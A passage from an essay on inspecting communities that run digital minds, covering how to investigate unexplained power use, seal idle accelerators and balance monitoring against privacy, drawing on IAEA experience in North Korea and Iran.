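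Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to whole galaxies. They examined about 100,000 galaxies that WISE had observed and found none in which a civilisation could be turning more than 85% of the starlight into waste heat in the range they studied. In 50 of them, the infrared light was strong enough that the figure could exceed 50%. But dust also absorbs starlight and emits it as infrared, so a civilisation isn't needed to explain that light.

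Such surveys can rule out only the largest structures. A tenth of the light from a red star with a hundredth of the Sun's output is about 4 × 10^23 watts. That would run 4 × 10^20 minds on accelerators like the example's, or about 50 billion for every person alive today. A civilisation could run a trillion minds around such a star on 10^15 watts without changing the star's infrared light enough for Suazo and colleagues to detect. One hidden mind on one accelerator gives off a kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater.

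## Acting on a gap in the accounts

When the accounts don't balance, inspectors know only that at least one of their figures is wrong. In the example month, the meter showed 8,290 kW, but the declared work should have drawn 8,200 kW. A hundred accelerators running hidden minds would explain the extra 90 kW, but so would several ordinary mistakes. The inspectorate has to find the cause quickly because any hidden minds keep running during the investigation. If a mind needs 10^15 operations per second, those hundred accelerators could run 11.5 mind-years of hidden computation during a six-week inquiry.

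### Checking the figures first

Inspectors should first copy the month's job logs, repair records and meter data on the day of the alarm, because computation leaves little evidence except logs, which an operator can delete in seconds. They can then look for the cause, starting with the checks that disturb the community least.

| Possible cause | What would produce 90 kW | How inspectors can check |
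|---|---|---|
| Late reading | Eight extra hours of energy in the month's total | Compare the times of the meter readings with the job log |
| Meter bias | A meter that reads 1.1% high | Put a freshly calibrated meter on the same cable |
| Ageing machines | 11 extra watts for each busy accelerator | Meter a sample and compare it with the machines' first tests |
| Inefficient code | Declared jobs that run 1.25% longer than expected | Rerun a few jobs that contain no minds |
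| Unlogged maintenance | Stress tests on 1,000 idle machines for three days | Read the daily power figures and the repair records |
| Hidden work | 100 "idle" machines busy all month | Visit without notice |

Any of the innocent causes, or small amounts of several together, could account for the whole excess, so a dishonest operator will always have an excuse. Inspectors therefore need to check what else would be true if the explanation were correct. For example, three days of stress tests would add 900 kW on those days and nothing on the others, while steady hidden work would add 90 kW every day. The inspectors should get the community's explanation in writing before showing it the daily figures, so that it can't tailor its explanation to them.

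If every explanation for the gap has been ruled out, the inspectors ask to see the idle machines. An operator could stop the hidden programs when inspectors reached the gate, and cutting the power would erase the machines' working memory. But the meters would still be running, and if they showed power dropping by 90 kW within a minute of the inspectors' arrival on two visits, the community would struggle to call it a coincidence.

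### Who has to prove what

The IAEA can report a problem, or find a government in breach of its safeguards agreement, without proving that the government has diverted nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) recounts a letter sent in January, in which the agency told Iran that without declarations, reports and access it would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. The agency's board had made a similar finding in June 2025. On the same day, it found Iran in breach of its agreement because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several places.

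An inspectorate for digital minds could copy this arrangement and give one of three verdicts: the accounts balanced, the inspectorate could not verify them, or the community broke the rules. The inspectorate would have to show that a gap exceeded the alarm level, and the community would then have to explain it. If the community could not explain the gap, the verdict would be "could not verify". The inspectorate would need separate evidence to find that the community had run minds below the minimum standard.

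Refusing access can't count as that evidence, because innocent parties sometimes refuse too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, describe how Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them once sanctions ended. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow its government. The inspections never reassured the outside world, and the remaining doubt contributed to the 2003 invasion.

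Refusal must still have consequences, or every guilty community would refuse. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on verifying limits on AI, suggests consequences that increase in stages, such as closer inspection and then the loss of access to the other side's markets. If everyone knows the stages in advance, an honest community can decide whether its privacy is worth accepting them.

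False alarms burden even communities that hide nothing. At a 5% rate, one occurs about every 20 months. Each takes staff time, leads to a surprise visit and may make the community's neighbours suspicious. If inspectors halted the hall for a day to count machines, they could also interrupt the lives of up to 8,000 declared minds.

Running a second test before accusing anyone would clear most honest communities that fail the first. In the earlier example, where one community in 100 was hiding 150 accelerators' worth of work, only about 16% of alarms were real. After two alarms, the chance that the community is guilty rises to 78%, because an honest community fails both tests only once in 400 times. Requiring two alarms would also miss more hidden work, since a community hiding 100 accelerators' worth would fail both tests only about half the time. The second test needs a different meter and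 a fresh estimate of the expected power, because otherwise the same error could cause both alarms.

### North Korea and the missing history

In 1992, IAEA samples contradicted North Korea's account of its past plutonium production. The country claimed to have separated plutonium only once, but the samples showed more than one separation date. Plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium, which chemical separation removes, so the amount of americium that has built up since then shows when the separation took place.

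The agency asked for explanations and found them inadequate. It also wanted to see two undeclared sites near the plant. They appeared to hold nuclear waste that could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really separated. North Korea said they were military sites. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the agency's board reported it to the United Nations Security Council.

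The dispute continued into 1994, when North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor. The IAEA had wanted to set aside selected rods and record their positions, because measuring them could have shown whether this was the reactor's first load of fuel, as North Korea maintained. The operators mixed the rods up, and inspectors lost their best chance of reconstructing the reactor's history. A deal later that year froze the plant, but the IAEA never established how much plutonium the country had made before 1992.

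The samples were strong evidence that the declaration was false, but they couldn't show the size of the error. An inspectorate for digital minds would usually be in a weaker position, because an accelerator keeps no dependable record of the programs it ran last year, whereas plutonium carries traces of when it was separated. The side under suspicion may also control the remaining evidence during the dispute, as with the fuel rods, so inspectors have reason to copy logs on the first day.

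### Iran since June 2025

Iran shows what happens when inspectors lose a record they once had. The IAEA uses visits, seals and cameras to keep an unbroken record of where material is and what has happened to it, which it calls continuity of knowledge. Its inspectors worked in Iran until Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, then stopped for safety reasons. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw them all, and in early July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

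The last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is therefore for the day the attacks began. It was 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is about ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that 440.9 kg. The agency's goal is to check such material every month.

Inspections partly recovered that autumn. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures, and by 11 November there had been 11 inspections since late August, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). None was at a bombed site. On 20 November, the day the board adopted a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and inspectors stopped work once more. They have since returned only to the Bushehr power plant, most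 recently in September.

In February 2026 the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but the images do not show what the vehicles were carrying. The agency also does not know the exact location of the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. Reuters reports that Iran announced the plant on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began.

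In November 2026 the two sides still disagreed about who should move first. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran told the agency talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of attack, but said it was committed to resuming inspections when conditions allowed. The agency offered to return at short notice and suggested gradual steps. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

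Iran has a point about how the gap in the record began, since bombs rather than an Iranian refusal first drove the inspectors out. But the uncertainty about the uranium is just as large whoever caused the gap. An inspectorate's rules should therefore separate blame for a gap from the steps needed to repair it. A flood or a war could leave as large a gap in a community's record as a decision to cheat.

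### Starting a new account

If nobody has watched a site since its last balance, inspectors can't trust the old inventory or the list of what has entered or left, so they have to establish a new baseline. For Iran's uranium, the IAEA wants a special report from Iran on what remains and where it is, followed by visits to verify the report.

Uranium still exists for inspectors to weigh, but the agency is less hopeful about an earlier gap in its knowledge of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran ended its extra cooperation under the 2015 nuclear deal in February 2021, and in June 2022 it had the agency remove its remaining monitoring equipment for that deal, including 27 cameras (IAEA, 2022). Inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that it will not be possible to restore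 this knowledge. An analysis in The Cipher Brief (2022) quotes the agency's warning that considerable challenges would remain even if Iran supplied every record and the recovered data proved accurate.

After a gap in monitoring, inspectors can recount computing hardware, as they can uranium, but they cannot recount past operations. If the example site goes unmonitored for 60 days, inspectors can then check the accelerators, test the meters, make new recordings of the declared work and restart the accounts from that date. But the 2,000 idle machines could have supplied up to 329 mind-years during the gap, and undeclared work on the other 8,000 could have added more. The community's own logs might make a lower figure plausible, but unless someone independent secured those logs as they were written, the inspectorate should keep the 329 mind-years on its books as unverified.

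### Sealing the idle machines

The inspectorate can also reduce how much hidden work is possible. Most of the doubt in the example comes from 2,000 accelerators that are connected, in working order and supposedly idle. If the community disconnects 1,900 of them and inspectors seal them, the account changes considerably.

| | All 2,000 connected | 1,900 sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators explained by declared work | 8,000 | 8,000 |
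| Accelerators whose use is in doubt | 2,000 | 100 |
| Expected power | 8,200 kW | 8,010 kW |
| Power if every doubtful machine were busy | 10,000 kW | 8,100 kW |
| Most hidden work on those machines in 30 days | 164 mind-years | 8.2 mind-years |

The count and the seals now meet the working threshold of 100 accelerators without the electricity meter. Power readings could reliably detect hidden work only if it was equivalent to at least 1,500 accelerators, given a 5% uncertainty in the expected power. The community also saves 190 kW of idle power. However, if a mind needs only 10^13 operations per second, the 100 remaining machines could still supply 820 mind-years a month.

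The result depends on the seals. Inspectors must identify each accelerator before attaching the seals, or the community could have empty cases sealed and run the real machines elsewhere. The seals must secure the power and data connections as well as the rack doors, and inspectors must check that no second cable enters from behind.

Inspectors also need to know when a seal was opened. If they find every seal broken at a monthly visit and can't tell when it happened, the 1,900 machines could have supplied 156 mind-years. Active seals, which record each opening, could narrow the time of opening to within hours. The machines fill about 60 racks, so one inspector could examine every rack's seals in ten hours, at ten minutes a rack. Checking only a sample isn't worth the time saved, because the 100 unsealed machines already use up the whole threshold and opening even one more rack, with 32 accelerators,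 would exceed it.

The community would still have enough spares. If one busy accelerator in 20 fails each year, the community would need about eight replacements a week, and 100 machines would last three months even without repairs. A sudden increase in demand is harder to meet, because it would have to either wait for an inspector to open more racks or use a procedure that records an emergency opening.

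Sealing the idle machines does not check the 8,000 busy ones. An operator could still run a hidden mind on those, either under the name of a declared job or with power saved on declared work, so inspectors would have to keep examining the workloads.

### Power caps, separate rooms and smaller reserves

A cap on the hall's electricity supply would also limit hidden work. With 1,900 machines sealed, the rest need at most 8,100 kW, and a cap at that level would stop the community from running many more at full power. But ordinary circuit breakers can carry a few per cent more than their rating for hours without tripping. At five per cent, that would allow an extra 405 kW, so the cap would need electronic control.

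A fixed cap also leaves power for hidden work whenever declared work falls. Suppose all 10,000 machines are connected under a cap of 8,200 kW, and declared work needs only 7,000 of them one month. The hall should then draw 7,300 kW, and the spare 900 kW could power hidden work on 1,000 of the idle machines. To prevent this, the inspectorate would have to lower the cap each time declared work fell. Even then, more efficient chips could do more computation within the same limit.

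Dividing the site into smaller balance areas works best when it separates idle machines from busy ones. Suppose the community moves all 2,000 idle accelerators to a room with its own meter and leaves them switched on. The room should draw 200 kW, so a 0.5% error is 1 kW, and the meter could reliably detect hidden work on as few as four machines, compared with 150 on the main supply. If the idle power were uncertain by 5%, the minimum would be about 37 machines, compared with 1,500. If the machines are switched off, the room should draw nothing, and almost any sustained reading is a reason to visit.

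The simplest method is to own less surplus hardware. A community could sell machines it doesn't need or store them under the inspectorate's control. But if the rules penalise only idle machines, operators may fill them with pointless declared jobs to keep them connected. That would waste electricity and give inspectors thousands of extra workloads to examine, any of which could disguise undeclared computation. A limit on spare capacity should therefore come with a check that the declared work has some purpose.

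All these measures limit how the community can use its own property. Sealing is the most restrictive for the machines it covers, but it provides no information about what the other machines are doing.

### Transparency and security

Finer meters, by contrast, leave the community free to use its machines but show more of what it does with them. Coe and Vaynman think a similar problem explains why countries so rarely agree to limit their weapons. An agreement needs enough monitoring to make secret arming unattractive, but monitoring may also expose weaknesses a rival could exploit.

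Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. If the discount the model applies to later payoffs is left out, the first state has no reason to cheat secretly when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, k is its cost, and G is what the state gains by succeeding rather than being punished. The state loses S, the benefit of the agreement, if its cheating comes to light, either because the arming succeeds or because monitoring catches the attempt first, which has a chance of τ. Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1 and S is 10. To deter arming, τ must be at least 0.44 if G is 60, and at least 0.89 if G is 100.

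The second condition is an upper limit on τ. Above that limit, the inspecting side learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. If the limit is 0.6, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. In the model, if monitoring revealed nothing useful in a conflict, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

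Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, settings whose arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the wars, governments managed to limit large warships, which spies could count from outside, but not armies or air forces, which would have needed inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between transparency and security to be worst when the limited activity is small, easy to mistake for something permitted, and close to other secrets. Hidden minds running on a community's ordinary accelerators meet all three conditions.

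Daley applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs. Even a narrow series of compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival that combined the reports with power use, satellite images and hiring records might learn when the next model was due. Better AI analysis makes this problem worse because it helps inspectors find secrets as well as violations. A government must also consider what future systems might extract from stored data.

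Daley expects these pressures to reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict monitoring, which leaves more uncertainty. Opponents of the agreement then demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. His main remedy, which he calls filterability, is that the monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but considers it unproven against a hostile government.

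Small incidents can damage trust too. In May 2025 two inspectors at Iran's Fordow enrichment plant mistakenly took some pages describing its interior back to Vienna. They returned the pages within two weeks, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran barred the inspectors, although the agency maintained that they had not breached confidentiality.

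### How much a meter gives away

The amount a meter reveals depends on where it is and how often someone reads it.

| Readings | Number in a 30-day month | What they could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site, once a month | 1 | Total activity |
| Whole site, every hour | 720 | Daily rhythms, breakdowns and large new projects |
| Each rack, every minute | 13.5 million | When and where big jobs run |
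| Each accelerator, 10 million times a second | 2.6 × 10^17 | The type of program, and perhaps which one |

Some of the privacy at stake belongs to the minds. If each mind runs on its own accelerator, and the program does less work when the mind is quiet, detailed readings might show when the mind sleeps or becomes agitated. A welfare inspector might want that information, but the mind might not want anyone to have a continuous record of it.

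Defenders of metering can reply that the example community has already agreed to something far more intrusive. Inspectors may open every declared workload and see the programs and how the minds live. They learn very little from the site's total electricity use by comparison. Daley's AI laboratories differ because they would be trying to hide the same programs that the community lets inspectors read.

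The reply is convincing for a site meter read once a month, but less so for finer meters. A workload inspector visits occasionally and sees a sample, while a meter on every accelerator records all day and creates files that other people can copy. The inspectorate may also include people from rival communities. A site meter protects privacy partly because it is imprecise, but the same imprecision means it can miss a great deal of hidden work.

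One compromise is to record detailed readings but leave them unopened unless the balance fails. The IAEA tried something similar in Iran. From February 2021 its equipment kept recording while the data stayed in Iran under seal, so that inspectors could recover the record if Iran returned to the nuclear deal (IAEA, 2022). The equipment was removed in June 2022, and that September the agency was still waiting for the recordings. A community could likewise refuse to hand over its data after an alarm, when the inspectorate would need it most. It would be safer to give a third party an encrypted copy from the start. Opening it would require keys from both the community and the inspectorate, and an arbitrator could replace either key.

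The inspectorate could also give each community a choice. A community that values its privacy could seal 1,900 idle accelerators and keep a single site meter. If it wants all 10,000 ready for use, it would have to accept closer metering, at least of the machines it reports as idle.
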